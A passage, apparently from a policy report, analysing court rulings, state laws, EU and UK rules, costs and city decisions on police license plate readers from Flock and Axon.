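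1. Google supplied anonymous locations for all phones within 150 meters of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
2. Officers narrowed the list, and Google supplied two hours of locations for the remaining phones, including places outside the circle.
3. Officers narrowed the list again, and Google identified three users.

Okello Chatrie's phone entered the area of a robbery about ten minutes before it happened and headed toward a residential area right afterward. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that obtaining his location data was a search.

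The majority thought Google's records were even more revealing than those in *Carpenter*. They located a phone to within about 20 meters roughly every two minutes and could indicate which floor of a building it was on. Police could reconstruct anyone's past movements with almost no effort. Many people also used the service as a personal journal, which made the records more like private papers.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to trigger Fourth Amendment protection. The Court replied that there is no minimum amount, and that even brief monitoring can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political meeting. The short period was even less of a defense because officers could choose which hours to take from a complete record. The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. The Court rejected this argument too, partly because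 Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on and warned that their devices might not work properly without it.

Even if a court rules that something is a search, police can still do it with a valid warrant. The Supreme Court had agreed to consider only whether the police violated the Fourth Amendment, not whether a court should exclude the evidence. The trial judge had thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but had admitted the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. A defendant can therefore prove that a search was unconstitutional and still have the evidence used against them at trial.

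The decision also left lower courts to work out how it applies to plate readers. A plate camera records cars rather than phones, and only on public roads. But a plate database also lets police select a few hours from a much larger record of mostly innocent people.

### Norfolk's 176 cameras

Davis had ruled on Norfolk's network in January, five months before *Chatrie*. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, had sued the city, represented by lawyers from the Institute for Justice. Davis let the drivers challenge the collection of their data even though police had never looked up either one's plate.

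Norfolk had 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters and access to 43 cameras owned by others. The city covers 66 square miles and has more than 1,700 miles of road, so it had about one cluster for every 23 miles of road. The cameras recorded full plate matches for the two drivers an average of two to three times a day. On days with more than one match, the matches were typically 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. Both drivers' cars were among the 5% the system recorded most often.

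Davis concluded that the camera network did not come close to recording all of anyone's movements. He compared it to one of Baltimore's aerial photographs covered by black paper with 75 holes in it. The cameras could show that a car had passed a particular church, but usually not where a trip began, where it ended or where the driver stopped. Davis did not say when plate readers would become too intrusive, only that they had not yet done so, but he wrote that the result might be different if a city had a camera on every corner.

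In *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, a critique for the advocacy group Secure Justice, Parsi argues that Davis misidentified the harm. In Parsi's view, a city does the damage when it turns fleeting public movements into a lasting, searchable record, because someone can leak or misuse the data and people may change their behavior before any officer looks at it. This objection is strongest against Davis's reasoning that photographs nobody looks at reveal nothing about a person's movements. But he did not rest the decision on that point. He also considered what police could learn by searching the records, and still found too little for a constitutional violation.

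### A California plate in Oklahoma

The Oklahoma case began in May 2026, when Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, noticed Melisa Kyle's California plate and looked it up in Flock's national database. He found more than 50 sightings in several states over the previous month. He stopped the car, questioned Kyle about her travels, searched the vehicle and found a large amount of methamphetamine, according to Smalley (2026) in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*.

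Accounts differ on whether Alaniz saw a traffic violation before he searched the database. Smalley reports that he had already seen Kyle change lanes without signaling. According to Reason, he had not yet seen any violation when he gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search. Either way, a missed turn signal would not explain why he needed a month of her movements.

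On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. She relied heavily on *Chatrie* and described the database search as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice." She accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but pointed out that people carry phones through public places too, so a driver's visibility on the road did not decide the case. She was troubled that police could record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and later use the information for any purpose.

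The table compares the records in the main cases.

| Case | Source | Locations | Period | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Phone towers | 101 a day | 127 days | Yes |
| Baltimore, 2021 | Planes | Almost continuous while flying | 45 days | Yes |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | One city's plate readers | 2 to 3 a day | 21 days | No |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Google | One every two minutes | Up to two hours | Yes |
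| Oklahoma, October 2026 | National plate database | Just over 50 in all | One month | Yes |

Camera density, to which Davis gave a lot of weight, cannot explain why the two plate reader cases came out differently. Two to three matches a day for 21 days is 42 to 63 records for each Norfolk driver, about the same as Kyle's total, though the cameras recorded Kyle slightly less often per day.

The breadth of the search explains more. Davis considered one city's cameras, and state law keeps their data within Virginia, but Alaniz could follow Kyle across several states with one search. Fifty sightings across the country could show a long trip and who the driver might have visited, while the same number around Norfolk would mostly show a commute. Alaniz also had almost no reason to suspect Kyle, while the Norfolk police had not looked up the plaintiffs at all.

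How long a city keeps its data matters because even a sparse camera network eventually reveals a pattern in a driver's movements. At 2.5 sightings a day, a city that keeps data for 21 days holds about 50 records of a frequent driver. If it kept the data for 30 months, it would hold about 2,300 with the same number of cameras.

Davis also wrote before *Chatrie*, and the other judge wrote after it. Davis asked whether the cameras captured nearly all of a person's movements. That test became harder to defend after the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that two hours of phone data was enough to count as a search.

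### Later rulings and appeals

Most judges still side with the police. In *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (Reason, 2026), the Stanford law professor Orin Kerr describes *United States v. Riley*, the first plate reader ruling he knew of after *Chatrie*. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the Flock cameras of two California cities and obtained four photographs from each. The judge held that this was not a Fourth Amendment search because the photographs could not give police a detailed log of the defendant's movements.

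That reasoning is in tension with *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court refused to make protection depend on how much information police obtained. Courts would be more consistent if they asked what the whole database could reveal, however many photographs police retrieved. The judge in *Riley* partly considered this and found no evidence that police could have reconstructed the defendant's complete routes. Under that approach, the outcome could change as cities add cameras, even if officers still retrieve only four photographs.

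The day after Hill's decision, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras under the state constitution, which Reason calls a much more typical result. According to Flock Safety, a Washington appeals court was also not persuaded by a comparison of the company's photographs to phone or GPS tracking. In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to exclude plate reader evidence and called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Lewis saw the database as a set of snapshots and declined to speculate about what Flock might later be able to do.

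Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees a trend against warrantless use, but it is too early to call it one. Hill's decision does not bind other judges, and by early October she was, according to a law professor Smalley quotes, the first to hold that some plate reader searches require a warrant. *Chatrie* does, however, give defendants a much better argument than they had before.

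Appeals courts, whose decisions do bind the trial judges below them, have at least three cases to consider:

- The Norfolk drivers announced their appeal on the day they lost, according to the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk's License Plate Reader Surveillance* (2026). The case was still on appeal in late November. It goes to the Fourth Circuit, whose judges split evenly over Chatrie's phone data before the Supreme Court took his case, so the result is hard to predict.
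- The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, heard arguments in *United States v. Slaybaugh* on July 29 and had not ruled by mid-September. That appeal comes from Lewis's own court. The State of Georgia (2026) and 15 other states filed a brief supporting the government.
- The Sixth Circuit has the case of Lawrence Sturdivant, whom police linked to robberies around Cleveland. They had no plate number, so they searched two databases for the make, model and color of the robber's car. Crocker (2026), in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, describes a brief that EFF and the ACLU filed on November 9.

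The Cleveland case, *United States v. Sturdivant*, may be the most useful test because the trial judge came close to excluding the evidence. Judge Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" before admitting it. In an excerpt posted as *N.D.Ohio*, he compares the case with earlier ones, several of which involved fewer than ten records. He considered the evidence against Sturdivant a "qualitative leap forward" and warned that similar evidence gathered without a warrant might be at risk.

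The Norfolk appeal has also revealed how officers used the system. Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), citing The Virginian-Pilot, reports that officers gave reasons such as a stolen pet and "protestor identification" for their searches. These entries are relevant to Hill's concern that police can use the records for any purpose.

### What a warrant would change

A warrant requirement would bring back some of the labor that the cameras saved. Suppose a department searches past plate records 10,000 times a year and each warrant takes an officer an hour. Getting warrants for every search would occupy five or six full-time officers, so the department would probably drop the least useful searches. That would prevent many searches made out of curiosity, but might also prevent some that would have solved a crime.

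A warrant requirement for searches of past movements need not affect hot-list alerts. When detectives know a suspect's plate and have evidence against the driver, they should often be able to get a warrant. They would have more trouble at the start of a case, when they have only a description, as in Cleveland or in the search for the gray Nissan after the Brown University shooting.

Searching for a car by description resembles a geofence search, because police look through records of many cars to find one suspect. The officers in *Chatrie* got a warrant without knowing who the robber was, but courts may reject such warrants. Smalley reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi, citing *Chatrie*, rejected warrants for the data of every phone that had connected to a cell tower. He considered them general warrants, which let police search widely without naming a suspect. If other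 judges treat searches by car description the same way, even a warrant might not make them legal. Police can usually act without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping in progress.

### European and British rules

The European Union has banned some police uses of AI instead of leaving courts to decide case by case. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

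A list like Chicago's could fall under this ban if officers acted on its scores alone. A police force could use the word "solely" to evade the ban by adding an officer's review that rarely changes anything. Place-based forecasting generally falls outside the ban because it does not assess a particular person, so European police could still use a product like PredPol. The ban therefore mostly leaves the feedback loops and biased records that affect these forecasts to other laws.

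The Act also prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass its own law to allow any of these uses. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

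These limits would rule out much of what London's police do with live facial recognition. Their watchlists include people wanted for ordinary theft or for breaching court orders, and neither is on the EU's list of serious crimes. The ban on live facial recognition does not cover searches of stored images after a crime, which fall under separate rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, but it did not propose loosening the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition.

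Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, along with data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. In 2026 the High Court rejected a similar challenge to the Metropolitan Police from Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after a false match. The force can therefore continue using the cameras under its existing policy.

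American courts mostly decide these cases on whether police carried out a search. British courts decide them on whether the rules are clear enough, so a British force that loses can rewrite its policy and carry on. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework, with stronger safeguards for more intrusive uses and a single body to oversee them. Parliament would have to pass a law to give the framework legal force.

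### State laws on plate data

American states can limit plate readers without waiting for the courts, as Virginia did with a law that took effect in July 2025. As Davis summarizes it, police may keep plate data for 21 days, may share it only with other agencies in Virginia, and may use it only to investigate a suspected crime, to find a missing or endangered person, or to respond to certain hot-list alerts. The law also requires audits.

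Virginia's rules would have stopped a search like the one in Oklahoma, because Alaniz was not investigating any known crime when he asked for a month of Kyle's movements. But the rules are weaker than a warrant requirement. An officer needs reasonable suspicion that *someone* committed a crime, but no judge has to agree that a particular driver was involved. An officer could also enter a real case number to hide a personal search. The 21-day limit does not apply to data that police have already downloaded from Flock.

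States differ widely in how long police may keep license plate records. New Hampshire requires police to delete a record within three minutes unless it leads to an alert or an arrest or forms part of an investigation. Georgia's 2018 law allowed police to keep records for up to 30 months. Police in New Hampshire can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they can almost never look up where a car has been. The retention period therefore largely determines whether a city's police can only spot wanted cars or can also search everyone's past driving.

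Limits on sharing are harder to enforce. California has restricted transferring plate data since 2016, and its attorney general interprets the law as barring transfers to federal and out-of-state agencies. In October 2025 the state sued the city of El Cajon for sharing data with police elsewhere. Illinois auditors found federal authorities receiving plate data even though state law barred sharing it for immigration enforcement. Once another agency has copied the data, the state that collected it has little control over how long that agency keeps it. A state can avoid the problem by keeping fewer cameras on its roads. Florida transportation officials ordered plate readers off state highway land in August 2026, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days* (2026).

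A state law also matters less to a defendant if breaking it has no effect on the case. In an earlier Oklahoma case, a state judge agreed that state law barred prosecutors from using plate reader evidence, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024). But the judge upheld the search of the car because officers had smelled cannabis. Kyle got a better result under the Fourth Amendment because Hill excluded both the plate records that led the deputy to search the car and what he found in it.

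## What a city pays and what cities have decided

Courts and state laws leave most decisions about plate readers to city councils, sheriffs and police chiefs. These officials know the subscription price, but they have to estimate how much crime the readers will prevent and what other drawbacks they will have.

### The price of one prevented car theft

A city can work out what it pays for each theft that the cameras prevent:

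cost per theft prevented = C / (r × N)

Here C is the yearly cost of the cameras, r is the fraction of car thefts they prevent, and N is the number of cars that thieves would steal in a year without the cameras.

Fifty license plate readers at $3,000 each cost $150,000 a year. If they cut car theft by 11%, which is the headline estimate from the study of 216 agencies, a city with 500 car thefts a year would prevent 55, at about $2,700 each. A town with 50 would prevent five or six, at about $27,000 each. With the safer estimate of 5.2%, each prevented theft would cost about $5,800 in the city and $58,000 in the town.

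A town with so few thefts would probably buy fewer cameras. Ten would cost $30,000, or about $5,500 per theft prevented, if they prevented as many thefts as fifty would. But the study found no clear fall in thefts when it weighted every agency equally, so a small town can't count on an 11% reduction, or any reduction.

If each car theft costs the owner and insurer $10,000, fifty readers that prevent 11% of thefts would prevent enough losses to match their subscription in a city with about 136 thefts a year. If they prevent 5.2%, the break-even point is about 290 thefts. The city government pays for the cameras, but the savings go to car owners and insurers.

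### Staff time, audits and lawsuits

Cities must pay staff to check the hot-list hits from license plate readers. Hult reports in *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases* that 25 readers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, produced more than 2,100 hits in a month, while 28 readers in the much smaller city of Madison produced 323. At those rates, 50 readers would produce about 50,000 hits a year in a city like Sioux Falls and about 7,000 in one like Madison. If an officer or dispatcher who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes on each hit, the checks would cost about $101,000 a year in the first city and $14,000 in the second.

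The next table adds two more assumed costs. Each place pays $40,000 a year for an outside audit. Each also sets aside money for a $1 million settlement or data breach, assumed to happen once every 25 years in the city and once every 100 years in the town, which has fewer officers who could misuse the system. Settlements of that size have happened, as in the Minnesota case of database misuse.

| | City with 500 thefts | Town with 50 thefts |
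|---|---|---|
| Subscription for 50 readers | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Checking alerts | $101,000 | $14,000 |
| Outside audit | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Reserve for lawsuits and breaches | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Total per year | $331,000 | $214,000 |
| Cost per theft prevented, at 11% | $6,000 | $39,000 |
| Cost per theft prevented, at 5.2% | $12,700 | $82,000 |

The extra items more than double the city's bill. At 11%, preventing a theft still costs less than the $10,000 loss it avoids, but at 5.2% it costs more. In the town, the cameras cost more than they save in either case.

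Police use the readers for more than car theft. Richmond's police chief, Rick Edwards, says they help with everything from misdemeanors to homicides and spare witnesses from having to identify killers in court (Harris, 2026, *Richmond is Dropping Flock, But the Technology Could Remain*). If the readers save detectives as many hours as the alerts take up, the largest extra cost disappears. The table also leaves out harm that cities don't pay for, such as the fear of a driver who never sues after police hold them at gunpoint over a misread plate.

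### Prices in real contracts

The $3,000 price is realistic. An older price sheet, Flock Safety's *Flock Pricing*, lists that price for a fixed camera and $3,500 for one police can move. Long contracts bring the price down. In the City of Franklin's *Legislative Cover Memo* (2024), an Ohio official tells the council it can keep paying $2,500 per camera if it signs for five years, or $3,000 otherwise. Under a two-year contract from Flock Safety (2026), one small police department pays $21,600 a year for four single readers and two double ones.

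| Buyer | Readers | Cost per year | Cost per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, Ohio, with a five-year contract | 12 | $30,000 | $2,500 |
| Small police department | 8 | $21,600 | $2,700 |
| Richmond, Virginia | 99 | About $285,000 | $2,900 |
| Denver, from Axon | 50 | $150,000 | $3,000 |
| Buyer in *Revised Scope of Work* | 36 | $112,000 | $3,100 |
| Texas state police | Almost 1,200 | $5.3 million | About $4,400 |

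The Texas figure is one-third of a three-year, $15.9 million contract, and it may include installation. The Richmond figure is based on the assumption that $285,000 is the price for one year.

Installation can cost more than the subscription in the first year. Flock's price sheet lists one-time fees of $150 to $1,900 per camera, depending on the site, though the small department paid none. The $5,000 charge for a special roadside pole applies in California, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Tennessee, according to a Flock document in the City of Santa Ana's public records. If all fifty cameras needed this pole, the city would pay $250,000 upfront.

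Some cities now buy plate readers as part of a much larger package, which hides their price. In December 2026, Fresno, California, approved a five-year, $26.6 million agreement with Axon, a police technology company that competes with Flock. *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (Morano, 2026) reports that the agreement covers 88 plate readers and many other products, including software that answers non-emergency calls. At $3,000 each per year, the readers would account for only about 5% of the total. *Flock is out in Reno* (Heath, 2026) reports that Reno's agreement with Axon runs for eight years and costs $21.8 million. A council that later turns against the readers may find it hard to drop them without reopening the rest of the deal. Flock Safety's *The Price of Free LPR* (2026) warns buyers against getting locked in and against judging a system by its first-year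 price. Flock has an interest in making this warning because it is losing customers to Axon, but the warning is sound and applies equally to a five-year contract with Flock.

### Other ways to spend the money

Hot spot patrols are the easiest alternative to compare with cameras, because the trials in Los Angeles and Philadelphia also counted property crimes. In Los Angeles, officers spent about 17 hours in the targeted areas for each crime prevented, which would cost about $1,000 at $60 an hour. In Philadelphia, marked cars spent about 230 hours for each crime prevented, or about $14,000 at the same rate. The city in the budget pays $6,000 to $12,700 for each theft its cameras prevent, which is between the two patrol figures. The patrol figures are rough, because neither trial clearly showed that the patrols caused the drop in crime.

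The 2021 trial by Carter and colleagues measured harm in dollars, so its results can also be compared with the cameras'. It found $38.60 less harm from crime and overdoses for every 10.4 minutes of policing, or about $3.70 per dollar of officer time at $60 an hour. The city's cameras would prevent $1.70 of theft losses per dollar at 11% and 80 cents at 5.2%. However, officers in the trial went only to the places with the most forecast harm, and the trial's index included harms that a plate reader could hardly affect.

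Hiring officers has a much larger effect on the most serious crimes. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, estimated that American cities prevent about one homicide a year for every ten officers they add. If an officer costs $130,000 a year, preventing one homicide costs about $1.3 million. The $331,000 the city spends on its camera program would pay for two or three officers. Extra officers harm civil liberties too, since larger forces also made more arrests for minor offenses, disproportionately of Black people.

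Better lighting and cleaner lots can reduce crime without collecting data about anybody. *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) reports that serious outdoor crime at night fell by at least 36% in New York public housing developments randomly assigned temporary streetlights. In Philadelphia, Branas and colleagues (2018) randomly chose which of 541 vacant lots to restore. Around restored lots in neighborhoods below the poverty line, gun violence fell by 29% and burglary by 22%. People living near restored lots also said they socialized outdoors much more, the opposite of a chilling effect. Clearing and planting a lot costs roughly $1,600, so $150,000 would pay for about 90.

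A city can't turn these percentages into a cost per crime without knowing how many crimes happen around each light or lot. The New York and Philadelphia results also come from places with a lot of crime, and the next ninety lots would probably do less good than the first. It also makes little sense to compare a prevented homicide with a prevented car theft by price alone. The evidence for lights and lots is stronger in one respect, because it comes from randomized trials, while the 11% estimate comes from a comparison study. Cameras may still be a good purchase for a city with many stolen cars, but a low subscription price doesn't make them the cheapest way to reduce crime.

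### Cancellations and new customers

The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 local governments that canceled plate reader contracts or chose not to renew them between January 2025 and October 22, 2026. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company, so it understates how many customers Flock Safety lost. It also has at least one apparent duplicate, since Newburgh, New York, appears in both September and October. More governments have left since then, including Columbia, Missouri, where the council voted 5–2 in November against renewing (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

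Secure Justice, an advocacy group in Oakland, separately counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, according to TechSpot (2026). Ninety of them dropped it in August 2026, four times as many as in July. The state orders in Texas and Florida came in the last days of August, so they can't explain most of that jump. News of officers stalking women probably contributed more.

Flock told TechSpot that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but did not say how many customers it had added. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations in almost eight months of that year. If Flock used a similar count, it had signed about 1,650 new cities, close to a third of the 5,000 communities it says use its products. It may instead have left contracts that ended early out of its nonrenewals. Early terminations make up 21 of the 30 October entries in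 the Institute for Justice's list. Flock also gave its ratio before the fall cancellations, and it announced layoffs in December. Even so, 284 governments are less than 6% of 5,000 communities, so most places with the cameras have kept them.

Officials who gave reasons mostly cited residents' objections, distrust of Flock and fears about who could see the data. Some were reacting to a specific event. Cumberland, Rhode Island, canceled after a lawsuit over a false arrest; Ledyard, Connecticut, after a data breach; and Maries County, Missouri, after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. Cost came up less often, although Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut." Hardly any of the entries for September and October include a claim that the cameras had failed to reduce crime. The police chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said his department couldn't persuade the public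 to trust the system.

### The Texas and Florida orders

In late August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop spending money on Flock cameras, but the state did not ban them. The Texas Tribune (2026) had been asking about the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, a small agency that had spent at least $30 million on at least 3,200 cameras. Its chair had hoped to use its money to cover the whole state with cameras. The money came from a 2023 law that added $1 to car insurance policies to fight catalytic converter thefts. According to The Texas Tribune, lawmakers had not discussed spending it on cameras before they passed the law.

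Because of these grants, many Texas police departments did not pay the price in the budget above. A department will accept a free camera even if it prevents very little crime, because the camera costs the department nothing. When the grants stopped, Dallas police said they would cancel 321 state-funded cameras, according to *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Keeping them would have cost the city almost $1 million a year, at $3,000 each. Plano also turned its cameras off, but Carrollton renewed its contract for 82, according to *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026).

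The order doesn't affect federal funding. An Abbott spokesman said most of the outside funding for Texas cities' cameras comes from the federal government, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Abbott pauses state funding as Texas cities ditch Flock cameras* (2026).

On August 31, Florida's transportation department revoked every permit it had given local police for plate readers beside state highways. It gave agencies 30 days to take the readers down, after which the state would remove them, and said it would approve no more permits, according to The Capitolist's *FDOT Revokes Permits for License Plate Readers on State Highways* (2026). Its memo cited a rapid increase in installations, reports of misuse and privacy concerns, according to WLRN's *FDOT revokes permits for Flock cameras installed on state land* (2026). Unlike the Texas order, which concerned Flock, Florida's applies to readers from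 any company.

The state's order doesn't cover city and county roads, where most of Florida's plate readers are, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida agencies blocked from putting Flock cameras on state highways* (2026). The Tampa Police Department (2026) had to remove only 17 readers and defended the technology as it did so. Jacksonville's sheriff went much further than the state required and stopped all use of plate readers in the county, as he announced in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's *JSO Discontinues Use of License Plate Readers* (2026).

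### Denver changes supplier

Denver's council voted 7–6 for the one-year contract with Axon on March 31, 2026, the day the city's Flock contract ended. Axon still had to install its readers. According to Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* (2026), the new system would have 50 cameras instead of 111. Only Denver police and the fire department's arson investigators may search it, and they must enter a case number and a reason. The city owns the data and keeps them for 21 days. Axon may not sell the data or use them to train AI.

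Council members disagreed about whether a contract was enough. Kevin Flynn thought the contract would protect residents better than an ordinance because it spelled out the controls in more detail, according to Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). Sarah Parady worried that without an ordinance the mayor and police could expand the system by themselves, as she said they had done with Flock. A contract can be more precise, but the city and company can change it at renewal a year later, while an ordinance stays in force until the council repeals it.

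Other cities are also replacing Flock with Axon. Cleveland's council expects to vote on an Axon contract on December 7, 2026 (Lewis, 2026, *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*). Privacy experts told NPR that Flock's competitors are no better (Diaz, 2026, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*). A new supplier can give a city better terms on data ownership and sharing, the issue over which Los Angeles police declined to renew with Flock in July. But the cameras still record every passing driver, and officers can still search the records for someone they know.

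### Richmond and the shrinking network

Richmond's mayor, Danny Avula, announced on October 10, 2026, that the city would let its Flock contract expire the following summer. He cited growing public concern and the decisions of nearby governments to leave Flock. Neighboring Henrico County had just ended its own contract. Avula said the tool was "less useful" now that others had stopped using it, according to the Institute for Justice.

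The savings from sharing cameras shrink when neighbors leave. If ten departments with 20 cameras each share their records, each pays $60,000 a year to search 200 cameras, or $300 per camera. If three leave, the other seven still pay $60,000 each but can search only 140 cameras, or about $430 per camera. One department's exit may therefore lead others to leave, and a city that bought cameras for access to a regional network may be able to search only its own after two years.

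Avula suggested that a closed Virginia network, with local rules and local control of the data, would change his mind about plate readers. Such a network would keep many of the nearby cameras that detectives need most. It would also cut off police in distant states, who account for much of the privacy risk and probably little of the benefit. It would still need enough Virginia departments to join.

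### Five options

A city that refuses plate readers has no plate records for an officer to misuse or a hacker to steal. Englewood, a suburb of Denver, canceled its Flock contract in September 2026 and also rejected a proposal to replace the cameras with Axon's. Refusing them makes most sense where cars are seldom stolen, because the town gives up little. But police lose leads, especially when a witness has seen a car but not its plate. Residents also gain only partial privacy. The city of Newburgh has canceled its contract, but the neighboring town of Newburgh still uses the cameras, and residents of one will often drive through the other.

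A pilot lets a council see results before it commits. Lakewood, California, tried 59 plate readers and ten video cameras, and its council reviewed the results and heard from more than 40 people in March 2026 before deciding whether to keep parts of the system, according to the City of Lakewood's *Council Recap* (2026). But one city's pilot can rarely show whether cameras reduce crime. In a city with 500 car thefts a year, chance alone typically changes the difference between two years' totals by about 31, so even a true fall of 55 would not quite be statistically significant. In a town with 50 thefts, the typical change from chance is about ten, enough to hide a fall of five or six.

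A single city can still use a pilot to measure how many alerts are correct, how many stops and arrests follow, how much time they take and how often officers break the rules. To measure the effect on crime, several cities would have to pool their data and install the cameras in random order. They would also need to agree beforehand what result would make them end the program, because a department that has used a tool for a year will have success stories whether or not crime has fallen.

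Many cities keep their license plate readers but limit how police use them. Oklahoma City renewed its contract in August 2026 with new oversight of Flock (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). Dunwoody, Georgia, delayed its renewal twice while it negotiated better safeguards. Police there also send drones to shoplifting calls. The mayor says shoplifting has closed stores and eliminated hundreds of jobs (Lee, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*).

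Each limit prevents a different problem. A short retention period reduces what anyone can learn about a driver's past movements, but police who identify a suspect's car after two weeks may find nothing. Richmond cut its period from 21 days to seven. Requiring a case number makes searches easier to audit, although an officer can enter the number of an unrelated case. A ban on outside sharing keeps other agencies out but removes much of the network's value. Warrants for past movements offer the strongest protection but take the most time. Colorado lawmakers filed a bill to require warrants after search logs showed that federal immigration agents had asked Denver police for data hundreds of times, according to Hult.

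These rules may also fail without anyone in the city noticing. The police chief in Mountain View, California, designed a pilot that barred out-of-state sharing and access for immigration enforcement. According to Lee, an audit then found that the system had not enforced those limits and that federal agencies had accessed the data. The city shut off all 30 cameras, and in February 2026 the council voted unanimously to end the contract. A council that relies on limits therefore has to test them, for example by asking an outside agency to attempt a forbidden search.

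Requiring council approval moves the decision from the police department to officials voters can remove. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras in September 2026 and barred officials from deploying more without council approval. In Los Angeles, any new plate reader contract now needs public input and a vote by the civilian commission that oversees the police, according to The Record. A public vote makes officials explain the cost and the rules, and it would have exposed grants like those in Texas much earlier. It can also delay a useful purchase, and council members may side with whoever attends the meeting, since few of them have time to read evaluations.

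The order of the votes matters too. Fresno's council bought its readers first and has promised to vote on rules for their use before turning them on. By then it will have signed a five-year agreement, so it will have less power to insist on strict rules than it had before buying, though it can still refuse to turn the cameras on.

Outside audits address the weakness of having a department check itself. Mourtgos and Adams, writing in City Journal, consider them the most important reform. They point to the FBI, which regularly audits the agencies that use its databases and can cut off those that break the rules. They doubt that Flock can fill this role, because a company that sells subscriptions has a reason not to embarrass its customers. Illinois officials discovered through an outside audit that immigration authorities were receiving plate data.

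Auditors can find misuse only after it has happened, and only if the search records are detailed enough to check. A $40,000 audit would also cost more than ten readers, so a small town may pay more for the audit than for its cameras. A state auditor could check a random sample of departments every year for much less per department, and officers in every department would know that theirs might be chosen. Madison uses a cheaper method, in which a supervisor reviews the search statistics each month. This may deter ordinary officers from misusing the system, but not a supervisor or chief.

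Some of these options work better together. Mourtgos and Adams point out that deleting records sooner leaves an auditor less potential misuse to look for, and that giving fewer officers access could make it acceptable to keep records longer. A city could, for instance, keep records for 30 days but let only ten trained detectives search them, or let every officer search them but delete them after three days.

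### What a single city cannot control

Once a city shares its records, it depends on other agencies to follow its rules. Hutto, Texas, ended its use of Flock because police elsewhere could search its data without being bound by its policies. Even a city that blocks outside access must trust its own officers. Richmond barred federal agencies outside Virginia from its system, but in 2026 its police department disclosed that a sergeant had shared data with an FBI agent investigating a homicide in Washington. A year earlier, an analyst at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had used Richmond's system for immigration cases.

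Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, promised that no federal agent could ever get the city's data from Axon, but the contract can't guarantee that. Under the contract, outside requests go to the City Attorney, who can fight them in court. A judge could still order the city to hand over any data it has collected and not deleted.

States can block license plate readers that a city wants or install them where a city has rejected them. Florida cities can no longer put them beside state highways. In Texas, the state police installed Flock cameras along Austin's major roads after the city rejected plate readers, according to *Austin rejected license plate readers. DPS has brought them back* (2026) by Ban the Cams, a group that opposes the cameras. State policy allowed police to keep the data for a year, compared with the seven days the city had favored.

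City councils also largely lack control over private cameras. A council can forbid its police to search the feeds of a homeowners' association or shopping mall, but it usually has much less power over whether the owner records passing cars or shares the results with police in the next county. State lawmakers can regulate both. A Florida Senate bill proposed to authorize private plate readers on private property, with limits on how owners use the data. If police lose cameras on public roads while private ones remain, they will have a stronger reason to ask the owners for access, so a city that wants its limits to be effective would have to apply them to searches of private cameras too.
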